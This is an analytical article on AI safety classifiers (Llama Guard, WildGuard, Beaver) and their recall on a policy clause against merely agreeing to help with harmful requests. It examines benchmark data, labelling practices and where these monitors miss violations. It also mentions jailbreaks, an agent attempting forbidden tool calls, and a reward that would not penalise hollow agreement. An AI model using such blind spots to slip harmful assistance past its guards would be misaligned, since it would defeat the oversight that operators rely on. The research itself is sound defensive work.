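# Safety classifiers and policy clauses they were not trained to enforce

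## Safety classifiers, policy clauses and recall

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt to an AI system, or a prompt together with the system's response, and judges whether the text breaks a policy. Developers also call it a guardrail or a guard model. The application around it uses that judgment to pass or block the text.

A safety classifier learns what counts as a violation from labelled examples. The company that deploys it usually has its own policy, which may contain a clause that the people who labelled the examples never applied. The classifier may miss most violations of that clause, or it may enforce the clause nearly as well as those it learned in training. Researchers have only recently begun to measure which of these happens.

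### What goes in and what comes out

A safety classifier can screen the user's prompt, the language model's response, or both. An input guard checks the prompt before the model sees it, so it can stop a jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) before the model uses compute to generate an answer. An output guard checks the response before the user sees it, which matters because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. This can delay the response, since the application may have to hold text back until the classifier returns a verdict. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA, explains that some products screen only the prompt or only the response, and that a single model can score both in one call.

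Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an example of the format. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the model a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, the format of the answer, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the categories violated. In their worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

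WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, splits the judgement differently. It returns three labels for each exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates refusal from harm because neither label determines the other. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, refusing and explaining the command are both harmless, but the refusal is a mistake. The same separation matters when a policy forbids agreeing to help.

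### Fixed categories and supplied policies

A fixed-taxonomy classifier has its categories of harm built into its weights, so changing them requires retraining. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025), a paper written partly by staff of the moderation company Zentropi, puts WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's omni-moderation in this group. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy as input along with the conversation, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian are of this type.

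Custom policies are attractive because they can cover cases that no general list of harms does. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. "Do not offer refunds" is a sensible rule for an airline, but no standard safety taxonomy includes it. In another of the paper's examples, a medical service may want to block sexual content but allow anatomical content. The paper defines a policy as a set of one or more rules, and breaking any rule breaks the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) distinguishes assigning an exchange to a risk category from applying a policy supplied in context.

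Some classifiers are hard to place in either group. Llama Guard takes its category list in the prompt, and Inan and colleagues report success with new policies without further training, but *GSPR* (2025) lists it as having a fixed taxonomy. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe ShieldGemma as fixed, but Artificial Analysis' comparison includes it among the models designed to take a guideline at run time. Other designs fall between the two groups. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system whose operators choose, for each request, which existing categories are active and how sensitive detection should be. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one with a default taxonomy that operators can narrow, extend or add to.

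A model can accept a policy as input and still return verdicts that hardly depend on it. Suppose every training example includes the same policy text, with labels that follow that policy. A model might learn to compare the conversation with the text, or it might ignore the text and learn directly which conversations are labelled "unsafe". Both methods fit the training data equally well, so nothing in the training favours using the policy text, and the difference shows up only when someone changes the policy.

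Llama Guard's training went slightly beyond this. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under one taxonomy of six harm categories. During training, Inan and colleagues randomly dropped categories that an example did not violate. They also made examples in which they dropped every violated category and changed the label to "safe", and they shuffled the category numbers. A model can learn from this to ignore a category that is missing from the prompt, but none of the examples change a category's definition or add a rule that the labels never covered. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) similarly criticises the developers of LlavaGuard, an image classifier, for advertising it as configurable but training and testing it within a single policy.

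Chakrabarti and colleagues call the two outcomes policy interpretation and policy memorisation, and add that vague policies make the problem worse. A rule against "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model succeed by relying on general associations with offensiveness, whereas a rule that names the groups and defines the offence can force it to use the text. The usual remedy is to vary the policies in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), also on images, pairs the same picture with one policy that should block it and another that should pass it, so the model can't rely on a fixed link between picture and answer. Variety may not be enough, since Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, found that DynaGuard, which Hoover and colleagues trained on some 40,000 policies, usually kept its verdict after the violated rule was removed.

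### A clause about agreeing to help

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) study the addition of a commitment-to-assist clause. Under this clause, an assistant breaks the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing explicitly harmful.

For example, a user might ask for help breaking into a neighbour's flat, and the assistant might give any of four responses. A content-only policy forbids responses that contain harmful material. A second policy also includes the commitment-to-assist clause.

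| Response | Content-only policy | With the added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the assistant declines | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bare agreement: "Sure, I can help with that", and nothing more | Allowed | Violation |
| Agreement, then harmless text: the same opening, followed by a paragraph on the history of door locks | Allowed | Violation |
| Full answer: working instructions for getting in | Violation | Violation |

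The policies differ only on the two responses that promise help but don't give any. Whether such a promise is a violation depends on the request. "Sure, I can help with that" is fine after a question about a flat tyre. An annotator can often apply a content rule by reading the response alone, but to apply the commitment-to-assist clause she has to read the request, decide whether it is harmful, and then decide whether the response accepts it. That last decision can be awkward if, for example, an assistant opens with "Sure" and then explains how to call a locksmith for one's own front door. The policy's author has to decide whether the opening or the whole response counts.

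Sandoval and Topcu do not argue for the clause, but it is easy to defend. In a longer conversation, the assistant can agree in one turn and provide the harmful content in the next. An assistant with access to tools may agree and then send a message or run a script, and the harmful step may never appear in the text that an output guard reads. Blocking the agreement stops the exchange before there is any harm to undo. Bare agreement is also a sign that the language model failed to refuse, which an operator may want to know whatever happens next.

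One argument against the clause is that "Sure, I can help with that" gives the user nothing usable. An operator who screens every turn gets another chance to block the instructions when they arrive, and one who runs a good input guard may have already stopped the request. The clause also makes errors about the request more serious. If a classifier wrongly treats the question about killing a Python process as violent, a content-only policy still supports passing the harmless answer, but under the clause the agreement itself becomes grounds for blocking. Assistants agree to most requests, so there could be many such errors.

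Artificial Analysis advises consumer chat and creative tools to lean towards leaving safe content alone, and child safety or clinical tools to lean towards catching harm. By that reasoning, the case for the clause is stronger in an agent that can act on accounts and files than in a story-writing tool. The case is weaker if the operator separately checks each of the agent's actions before it runs.

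### Recall and the measures around it

To measure enforcement one needs a reference verdict for each item. It comes from a policy judge, meaning the human annotators or the language model whose application of the written policy serves as the correct label. Four measures then compare the classifier with the judge:

- recall = violations the classifier flags / all violations
- clause recall = violations of one clause that the classifier flags / all violations of that clause
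- over-blocking rate = allowed items the classifier flags / all allowed items
- adherence = verdicts that agree with the policy judge / all verdicts

If π is the share of items that are violations, R the recall and B the over-blocking rate, then

adherence = πR + (1 − π)(1 − B).

Many benchmarks instead report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. Some report specificity, which is 1 − B. Sandoval and Topcu point out that a rise in adherence means more agreement with the judge, not with the policy itself, so any error the judge makes in interpreting a clause carries over into the score.

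Clause recall needs more detailed labels than the other measures. The judge must record which clause each item violates, so a dataset labeled only "safe" and "unsafe" is not enough. Sandoval and Topcu use a language model as the judge and have it output the rule that fired. But when the classifier outputs only "unsafe", a flag counts as a success whatever the reason for it. For example, if a classifier blocks a response that only agrees to help because the user's request contained an alarming word, that flag counts fully toward recall on the commitment-to-assist clause.

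A single overall figure can hide a poorly enforced clause almost completely. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 violations, 900 of trained clauses and 100 of the added clause, with each violation belonging to one clause only. The classifier flags 84% of the violations of trained clauses and 72% of the others. The numbers are invented, but the distance between them is about the twelve points that Sandoval and Topcu measured on one dataset. Overall recall is

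(900 × 0.84 + 100 × 0.72) / 1,000 = (756 + 72) / 1,000 = 0.828.

An operator who expected recall of 0.84 would see a shortfall of 1.2 percentage points and might attribute it to noise. But on the added clause, the classifier misses 28% of violations, compared with the 16% it would miss at the trained level. The overall shortfall is this gap multiplied by the added clause's share of violations, here 0.12 × 0.1, so the rarer the clause, the harder the gap is to detect from overall recall.

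The recall gap is even harder to see in adherence. If the same 1,000 violations are mixed with 9,000 allowed items, and the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the allowed items, adherence is (828 + 8,550) / 10,000, or 0.938. It would be 0.939 if recall were equal on all clauses, and still 0.931 if the classifier missed every violation of the added clause.

Uneven enforcement is common enough in practice to matter. *PolyGuard*, a benchmark of 19 guardrail models, reports that many of them vary widely in F1 across risk categories. In tests by Chakrabarti and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught 84% of violations of a self-harm policy and 43% of violations of a sexual-content policy. They wrote the policies themselves, so part of that difference may come from how they defined violations.

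### Three things that "new" can mean

Researchers say that a classifier "generalises to something new" to describe at least three different situations, and a classifier that succeeds in one may not succeed in the others.

A known harm may appear in new wording, as when a jailbreak puts a request for weapon instructions inside a play script. The policy rules have not changed, so the correct verdict is the one the classifier was trained to give the plain request. To reach it, the classifier has to recognise the same request in an unfamiliar form.

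A policy clause may cover a category of harm that is new to the classifier. For example, a classifier trained on violence, hate and self-harm has had no reason to treat a refund as a violation, but an airline's policy may ban refunds. The classifier then needs to identify a subject that its training labels never marked, and it can get that subject from the policy text only if it uses the text.

Alternatively, the subject may stay the same while the rule about what counts as a violation is new. The commitment-to-assist clause is an example. The policy already covered burglary, and the clause changes the threshold for a violation from giving instructions to agreeing to give them. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a similar example involving AI agents. If an agent tries a forbidden operation and the tool call fails, the agent has violated a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing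 it.

A real policy update can combine these kinds of change. *SingGuard* (2026) lets an operator supply a subset of the default rules, a narrower or broader version of them, or entirely new rules for a domain. A subset only turns categories off, while a new domain rule may add a category and a broadened rule may change what counts as a violation within an existing one.

The distinction matters most when an added clause contradicts what the classifier learned in training. A classifier may never have seen a refund in its training data, but it may well have seen an assistant reply "Sure" to a harmful request without providing anything harmful. If the labels followed a content-only policy, that example was labelled "safe", and to enforce the added clause the classifier would have to label it the opposite way. Good recall on a harm category that researchers kept out of training is therefore only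 weak evidence that a classifier can enforce this kind of clause, and good recall on jailbreaks is even weaker evidence.

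## How written definitions treat agreement without harmful content

Sandoval and Topcu count the commitment-to-assist clause as new to Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver (a classifier that scores each exchange with a single number), which they say learned only categories of harmful content. They say WildGuard's training already covered the clause. They cite a paper for each classifier but quote no labelling instructions. The instructions matter because the clause is new to a classifier only if its labellers accepted replies that said only "Sure, I can help with that", or never saw such replies. The published documents don't settle this for WildGuard. For Beaver, they suggest, if anything, that the clause was not new, contrary to Sandoval and Topcu's account.

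### WildGuard's three labels

Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard with a template that contains three questions (harmful request, refusal, harmful response) but no definition of harm. The model therefore learns what counts as a harmful response from the labels, most of which came from GPT-4. Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several language models with an instruction to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the results on all three questions, and the team recategorised items whose labels did not match the intended ones. When human annotators checked 500 items, they agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the refusal labels, 92% of the request labels and only 82% of the response-harm labels.

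Human annotators also disagreed most about response harm. Three people labelled each exchange in WildGuard's test set, and their Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. A bare agreement is plainly not a refusal, but whether it is harmful depends on what the annotator counts as harm, and the template gives no guidance on that.

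WildGuard could still have learned to flag agreement without harmful content, even without a written clause requiring it. Its training data include 10,551 harmful synthetic prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant response. If nearly all of those compliant responses contain harmful material, "the request was harmful and the assistant did not refuse" predicts the response-harm label almost perfectly. A model that learns this shortcut will also flag bare agreement, even if no labeller ever considered it. The output format makes the shortcut easy because WildGuard has already answered whether the request was harmful and whether the assistant refused before it classifies the response as harmful or not.

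An ablation by Rao and colleagues gives this idea some support. A model trained only on response harm averaged an F1 of 76.4 on public response-harm benchmarks, while the model trained on all three questions averaged 82.4. On their own test set, however, the difference was under one point (74.8 against 75.4).

Sandoval and Topcu may be right that WildGuard's training covers the clause in effect. WildGuard's high recall on the clause fits that explanation, but the shortcut would also produce high recall. The explanation can be checked directly because the training data are public and carry all three labels. If bare agreements appear among the exchanges labelled as a harmful request, no refusal and a harmless response, WildGuard's labels contradict the clause. If GPT-4 marked the bare agreements as harmful instead, Sandoval and Topcu's explanation holds.

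Sandoval and Topcu's judge applies the clause, so it should agree best with labels that also cover the clause. But comparing its verdicts with the labels in the two datasets they used, WildGuardMix and PKU-SafeRLHF, does not settle whether the labels do. Raw agreement is higher for WildGuardMix (93.0% against 91.9%), while Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is higher for PKU-SafeRLHF (0.838 against 0.766). Sandoval and Topcu also describe both datasets as human-annotated, which is only partly true of WildGuardMix. About 10,000 of the 11,708 WildGuardMix items they used come from the training portion, where GPT-4 produced most of the labels.

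The verdict also depends on which of WildGuard's answers an operator uses. Sandoval and Topcu use the response-harm answer. Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a wrapper for WildGuard that fails an exchange if either the request or the response is harmful. The wrapper also reports whether the response is a refusal, but this doesn't affect the verdict. Because a request for help with a burglary is harmful, the exchange fails under this rule whether the response merely agrees to help or refuses. An operator who wanted to enforce the commitment-to-assist clause could approximate it by blocking exchanges in which the request is harmful and the response is not a refusal.

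When Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter, they had GPT-4 label each response to a harmful prompt as compliance or refusal. They used the share of responses labeled compliance as the attack success rate, which WildGuard cut from 79.8% to 2.4% for one unprotected model. Under this measure, a response that only agrees to the request counts as a successful attack, whether or not the response would be labeled harmful.

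### Beaver and the risk left by a reply

Sandoval and Topcu cite *BeaverTails* (2023) for Beaver's training. In that dataset, crowdworkers judged each question and its answer together against 14 harm categories, and those judgements determined whether the pair was safe. The smaller release has 30,207 pairs, of which 57% are unsafe. The annotation guidelines in *Safe RLHF* (2023) count a pair as harmless if it "poses no risk" in any of their 14 categories. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a framework for applying new safety policies without retraining, similarly explains that an unsafe question in BeaverTails can belong to a safe pair if the answer removes or neutralises the risk.

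A reply such as "Sure, I can help with that" does not neutralise a harmful request, so the standard, taken literally, makes the pair unsafe. If so, Beaver's training already included something close to the commitment-to-assist clause. This is an inference from the wording, however. An annotator could reasonably have checked the pair against the list of categories, found no theft in a promise to help with a theft, and marked it safe.

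The category names may even have led her toward different answers. Rao and colleagues list one category as covering violence, aiding, abetting and incitement, and an offer to help with an assault might count as abetting. The name of the category for financial crime, property crime and theft doesn't mention aiding or abetting.

Whether a labeller judges an answer alone or together with its prompt can change the label. In the sample of BeaverTails that *CourtGuard* examines, most label flips came from the dataset's practice of judging whole pairs and from mismatches between taxonomies. A smaller share involved answers that opened with a disclaimer and then gave instructions. These are the reverse of bare agreement because they sound like refusals but supply the harmful content. A labeller who judges by the opening will mislabel both.

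If the literal reading is right, Beaver's weakness on the clause needs a different explanation from the one Sandoval and Topcu give. The crowdworkers may not have followed the guideline, or the data may have contained too few examples of bare agreement for the classifier to learn from.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a related dataset with 19 harm categories, whose annotators also graded severity by impact. Minor harm is brief, and the person recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs government or professional intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. Agreement without harmful content has no impact of its own, so an annotator who thought in these terms would probably have called it safe.

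### Llama-Guard-3 and the verbs in hazard definitions

Whether agreeing to help counts as a violation when the response contains no harmful content often depends on the verb in the hazard's definition. A promise of help does not violate a rule against responses that "enable" a burglary, because it does not let the user do anything new. "Encourage" is less clear. A promise of help may well encourage the user, but an annotator might apply the word only to responses that urge the user to act. "Endorse" is also unclear, because an assistant can agree to do something without approving of it.

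The industry consortium MLCommons gave its annotators a general test. Its guidelines, printed in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), define an unsafe response as one that "creates or increases the risk of harm" or makes the harm more severe. Annotators had to assume that the user was talking to a general-purpose chat model. Under that assumption, agreement without harmful content is more likely to count as safe, because a chat model that promises help has not yet given any. The same promise from an agent that can act on it might count as unsafe.

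If Llama-Guard-3 learned only content categories, as Sandoval and Topcu write, its labels probably treated bare agreement, without harmful content, as safe. An older version, Llama Guard 2, provides some indirect evidence. Rao and colleagues used content classifiers to detect refusals, counting a "harmful" verdict as compliance and a "safe" verdict as refusal. On harmful prompts, this should work well if a classifier treats every agreement to help as harmful. On the harmful prompts in WildGuard's test set, Llama Guard 2 reached an F1 of 82.2 and BeaverDam, a classifier from the BeaverTails project, reached 80.7. GPT-4, which judged refusal directly, reached 93.9. Some of that shortfall must come from explicitly harmful answers that the classifiers missed, so bare agreement can't explain all of it.

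### Judge rubrics in 2026

Sandoval and Topcu's rubric for their own judge has two tests for an unsafe exchange, one for harmful content and one for commitment to assist. It is the only rubric discussed here that explicitly classifies agreement without harmful content. An agreement followed by working instructions meets both tests, so whether it counts towards the added clause may depend on which rule the judge names.

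In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition of harm. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of a yes to a fixed question, and asked it whether a response "meaningfully helps cause harm" to people, property or society. A separate question asked whether the response declined or deflected the request. A response that only agrees to help would presumably get a no to both.

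That affects the experiment in which Lee and colleagues used Jev's answers as the reward for training a language model. In the basic set-up, the reward on harmful prompts is one minus the probability of harm, and the refusal question affects the reward only on other prompts. A model that answered every harmful request with only "Sure, I can help with that" would therefore receive about the same reward as one that refused. Lee and colleagues do not report such behaviour, but the reward does not discourage it.

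In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and validation, separately from refusal of harmful requests. In their largest model, a training method that cut sycophancy by 62% relative to ordinary fine-tuning raised refusal by only 2.1%. A rubric that penalizes excessive eagerness to please is therefore a poor substitute for one that tests whether the assistant agreed to help with something harmful.

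A judge may also have no fixed definition of harm. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge a set of principles and asked which of two responses followed them better. Because this method only compares responses, it gives no verdict on bare agreement alone. Under a principle against assisting crime, bare agreement would probably lose to a refusal but beat full instructions for the crime.

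The table sets out these definitions. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from the wording but that the source does not state.

| Source | Unit judged | Wording, in brief | Verdict on bare agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu, added clause | Request and response | Agreement to assist a harmful request | Violation (stated) |
| Rao and colleagues, response harm | Response, given the request | "Harmful", with no definition in the template | Open |
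| Rao and colleagues, attack success | Response to a harmful prompt | Compliance or refusal | Successful attack (inferred) |
| *BeaverTails* | Question and answer together | 14 harm categories; risk neutralised, as *CourtGuard* reads it | Violation if taken literally (inferred) |
| *Safe RLHF* | Question and answer together | No risk in any of 14 categories | Violation if taken literally (inferred) |
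| *PKU-SafeRLHF* | Question and answer together | 19 categories; severity by impact | Probably allowed (inferred) |
| *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* | Response from a chat model | Creates or increases the risk of harm | Probably allowed (inferred) |
| Lee and colleagues | Response, given the request | Meaningfully helps cause harm | Allowed (inferred) |

A definition's wording only partly predicts what a judge will do. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. Of those 30, Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 15 and WildGuard 16. Lee and colleagues would have expected Jev and Llama-Guard-3 to share only about three if their errors were independent. The three models were trained on different labels and answer different questions, but they miss many of the same harmful responses.

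A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts on borderline cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine frontier models on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the query, added a random string or swapped the order of two arguments. Mild doubt from the user changed 28% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts on compliant responses to WildGuard's adversarial prompts. Sandoval and Topcu's judge, GPT-5-Nano, was not among the nine. Its answers vary between runs because its temperature is fixed at 1, but Sandoval and Topcu stored one set of labels and reused it. If bare agreements are borderline for GPT-5-Nano as well, some of the labels for the added clause would have been different on another run.

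### Contrary labels and missing labels

If labellers marked bare agreements, meaning agreements without harmful content, as "safe", those labels contradict the written definition. If the training data contain hardly any bare agreements, the classifier has almost no labels for them. It may pass the same responses in both cases, but contradictory labels are harder to correct than missing ones.

Suppose the training data contain some bare agreements that the classifier cannot tell apart, and a share *q* of them carry the label "unsafe". If the classifier gives each a probability *p* of being unsafe, its average loss on them under the usual cross-entropy objective is

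−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. Consistently contrary labels mean that *q* is 0, so training pushes *p* towards 0. Divided labellers can have nearly the same effect. If 40% of the labels say "unsafe", the best *p* is 0.4, and a classifier that blocks at 0.5 will pass every one of these responses.

When the label is missing, the loss has no such term, so the verdict depends on which training examples the new one resembles. In a bare agreement, the harmful request resembles a typical violation, while the short, polite reply resembles a typical safe exchange. A classifier may rely on either. WildGuard's shortcut would be a case where the classifier happens to reach the right verdict this way.

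Bare agreements are probably rare in all of these datasets, because a language model that agrees to answer usually does so immediately. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a small number of labels can help. Wu and Wei trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5 models to tell true statements from false ones. In their fitted formula, a probe needs about 3,400/√*N* labels to close half the gap between chance and its lowest achievable error, where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the size of WildGuard, that is about 1,285 labels, and 100 labels would close only 7% of the gap. Judging truth is a different task and a probe is not a full classifier, so these figures are only a guide to scale.

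A dataset labelled only "safe" and "unsafe" makes the two cases hard to tell apart, since "safe" doesn't show which rules the labeller had in mind. Wu and Wei avoid this in one of their datasets by showing the same content twice, once with a clause that its source says it violates and once with a clause that it does not, so each "no" refers to a particular clause.

The difference affects how much new data an operator needs. If the training set has 2,000 bare agreements marked "safe" and the operator adds 500 marked "unsafe", the best *p* is 500/2,500, or 0.2, and the classifier still passes them all. The operator would have to add more than 2,000, give the new ones more weight, or relabel the old ones. If the label was missing instead, there are no "safe" labels to offset the 500 new examples. A classifier that reads the policy could in principle learn from both sets at once, because the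 old and new examples would come with different policy text, but only if it uses that text.

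## Direct measurement of recall on a commitment-to-assist clause

If a classifier's training labels marked bare agreements to assist as safe, or never covered them, the classifier should miss more of them than of ordinary harmful content. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Sandoval and Topcu found that recall for Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver was about twelve percentage points lower on the added commitment-to-assist clause than on the clauses they were trained to enforce. WildGuard, whose training they believe covered the added clause, flagged 91% of the clause's violations. The paper is mainly about correcting classifiers after release, but these figures describe the classifiers before any correction.

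### Data, verdicts and labels

The study ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, WildGuard-7B and Beaver on 16,422 exchanges from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11,708 from WildGuardMix. Each exchange is one prompt and one response in English. The PKU-SafeRLHF exchanges come from the dataset's test split, so a classifier trained on that dataset has not seen them. WildGuard's training data included items from the pool that supplied most of the WildGuardMix exchanges. Sandoval and Topcu removed ten categories of adversarial prompt from that pool, including fraud, violence and disinformation, to save them for another experiment, so the remaining harmful requests are less varied than those in the full dataset.

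All three classifiers ran at their ordinary settings. Llama-Guard-3 blocks an exchange when it gives "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe". WildGuard blocks it when it labels the response harmful, and Beaver blocks it when its score passes a cut-off.

The policy judge was GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model. It applied the rubric's two tests, for harmful content and for commitment to assist, to every exchange and returned a verdict and, in a field called `rule_fired`, the rule behind it. The exchanges on which the commitment rule fired belong to the added clause and form the clause set. The paper reports no manual check of which exchanges belong in this set.

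The recalls are means over ten random seeds. Each seed gives a different split of the exchanges, which keeps all responses to one prompt together and sets aside 20% for evaluation (about 3,280 exchanges from PKU-SafeRLHF and 2,340 from WildGuardMix). The correction method needs the other 80% for training and calibration. An uncorrected classifier needs no training, so its raw recalls come from ten overlapping samples of the same verdicts and stored labels. Close agreement between seeds would show that the result does not depend on the split, but not that another judge or dataset would give the same gap.

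### How large the gap is

Sandoval and Topcu plot the recalls of Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver in a figure, but in the text they give only the rounded gap on PKU-SafeRLHF. They don't give the size of the gap on WildGuardMix, but they write that one remains after correction, so there was presumably one before.

Other numbers in the paper put rough limits on the missing recalls. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

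where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement that chance would produce. On PKU-SafeRLHF the judge and the dataset's own labels agree on 91.95% of exchanges with a kappa of 0.838, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.503. If both mark a similar share of exchanges unsafe, that share must be close to a half. The same arithmetic gives about 18% for WildGuardMix, where kappa is 0.766. (It also allows 82%, which is implausible for a dataset that pairs so many harmful prompts with refusals.) The judge therefore found something like 8,000 violations in the first dataset and 2,100 in the second, counting both rules.

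Llama-Guard-3 disagreed with the judge on 13.6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF exchanges. If half the exchanges are violations, it missed at most 27% of them, a figure reached only if every disagreement was a missed violation. Its overall recall was therefore at least 0.73. With a gap of twelve points, its recall on the added clause can't have been much below 0.61. Beaver disagreed on 21.3%, and the same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.57 and 0.45. The true values are probably higher, because some of the disagreements must be over-blocking.

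Llama-Guard-3 seems to flag most violations of a clause that, according to Sandoval and Topcu, it was not trained to enforce. This may be because it reads the request as well as the response, and a request for help with a burglary looks alarming whatever the assistant replies. It may also be because many exchanges in the clause set contain explicitly harmful content.

The gap also depends on the classifier's cut-off. Suppose the scores for each group of violations follow a bell curve of the same width, and the default cut-off gives a recall of 0.84 on trained clauses and 0.72 on the added one. If the operator lowers the cut-off until recall on trained clauses reaches 0.95, recall on the added clause rises to 0.89 and the gap halves to six points. If the operator instead raises the cut-off until recall on trained clauses falls to 0.50, the gap widens to sixteen points. The classifier's scores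 are the same in all three cases. The twelve-point gap therefore describes two classifiers at their default settings, and an operator who has moved the cut-off should expect a different gap.

### WildGuard as a test of the explanation

Sandoval and Topcu conclude that the blind spot depends on the classifier and appears where training left out the clause. WildGuard's recall of 0.91 fits this conclusion. Architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, since Llama-Guard-3 has the blind spot and WildGuard doesn't, although both generate their verdicts as text. Beaver, which outputs a score, also has it.

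But this isn't a controlled experiment, because the three classifiers differ in many ways at once. Different teams built them from different training data. Beaver also has a different base model, since its internal state has 5,120 dimensions and the others' have 4,096. WildGuard generates answers about the request and the refusal before it classifies the response, which could help it with this clause even if its labels never covered bare agreement. Only one classifier is on the "covered" side of the comparison.

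WildGuard's recall of 0.91 also lacks a baseline. For the other two classifiers, Sandoval and Topcu compare recall on the added clause with recall on trained clauses. They leave WildGuard out of that comparison because they count the clause as part of its training. If WildGuard flags 97% of ordinary content violations, its recall on the clause is six points lower, and the contrast with the other classifiers is much weaker than it looks.

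WildGuard might flag more exchanges of every kind, which would raise its recall on every clause. It agreed with the judge more often than either of the others did on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. If half the exchanges are allowed, a disagreement rate of 9.4% could still mean that WildGuard wrongly flags up to about 19% of the allowed ones.

Sandoval and Topcu also scored the classifiers against the labels that came with each dataset, and those scores raise a further doubt.

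| Dataset | Classifier | Agreement with the judge | Agreement with the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% | 98.7% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% | 90.3% |

Every classifier agrees more with the dataset's labels than with the judge. The added clause could produce this pattern if the judge flags agreements to assist that both the original labellers and the classifiers let through. Random mistakes by the judge would also produce it.

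WildGuard's row for WildGuardMix is unusual. The judge differs from the dataset's labels on about 7% of exchanges, but WildGuard differs from them on only 1.3%. WildGuard therefore matches the labels rather than the judge on at least four-fifths of the disputed exchanges. This is to be expected, since it trained on many of these items. But if many of the disputed exchanges are agreements to help that the judge flagged under the commitment rule and the labels call safe, then WildGuard's training taught it the opposite of the clause. The paper does not break the disputed exchanges down by rule or give WildGuard's recall on the clause for this dataset. Low recall there would be hard to reconcile with the claim that its training covered the clause.

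A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same exchanges and change only the labels on bare agreements, "unsafe" for one copy and "safe" for the other. If training labels explain the gap, it should appear in the copy trained with "safe" labels and shrink or vanish in the other.

### Which exchanges the clause set contains

A full harmful answer that opens with "Sure" meets both of the judge's tests. Sandoval and Topcu describe `rule_fired` as naming "the rule that fired", in the singular, and do not say which rule takes priority when an exchange meets both. The output format in the judge prompt, which they release with their code, would show whether the field can hold more than one rule. If it can hold only one, GPT-5-Nano may still have had to choose which to record.

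This greatly affects the size of the gap. If the judge named the commitment rule only when there was no harmful content, the clause set contains just the agreements that a content-only policy would allow, and the twelve-point gap applies to those. If the judge sometimes named the commitment rule for full harmful answers, the clause set also contains exchanges that a content-trained classifier should flag. The same is true if the field can list both rules, in which case some exchanges count towards both recall figures.

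Let *b* be the share of the clause set that has no harmful content, and *D* the recall gap on that share alone. If the classifier flags the rest of the clause set as often as it flags violations of its trained clauses, then

measured gap = *b* × *D*.

A measured gap of twelve points could mean that *b* is 1 and *D* is twelve points, that *b* is 0.3 and *D* is forty points, or that *b* is 0.2 and *D* is sixty points. These are very different results for an operator who added the clause to catch bare agreements. In the last case, a classifier with a recall of 0.85 on trained clauses would catch only a quarter of bare agreements.

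Bare agreements are probably scarce in both datasets, which makes a small *b* more likely. Agreement followed by harmless text may be more common, such as when a weak model accepts a harmful request and then writes something too vague to be useful. Sandoval and Topcu do not report the size of the clause set or how much of it overlaps with harmful content.

### What errors by the judge would do

The judge's agreement with the dataset labels is fairly high, but it covers only whether an exchange is safe or unsafe. Breaking either rule makes an exchange unsafe, so the judge can correctly label an exchange unsafe but identify the wrong rule, without any change in kappa.

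Kappa isn't even a reliable measure of whether a judge's verdicts on bare agreements are correct. If the original annotators passed those exchanges, a judge that applies the added clause perfectly will disagree with them every time and get a lower kappa than one that ignores the clause.

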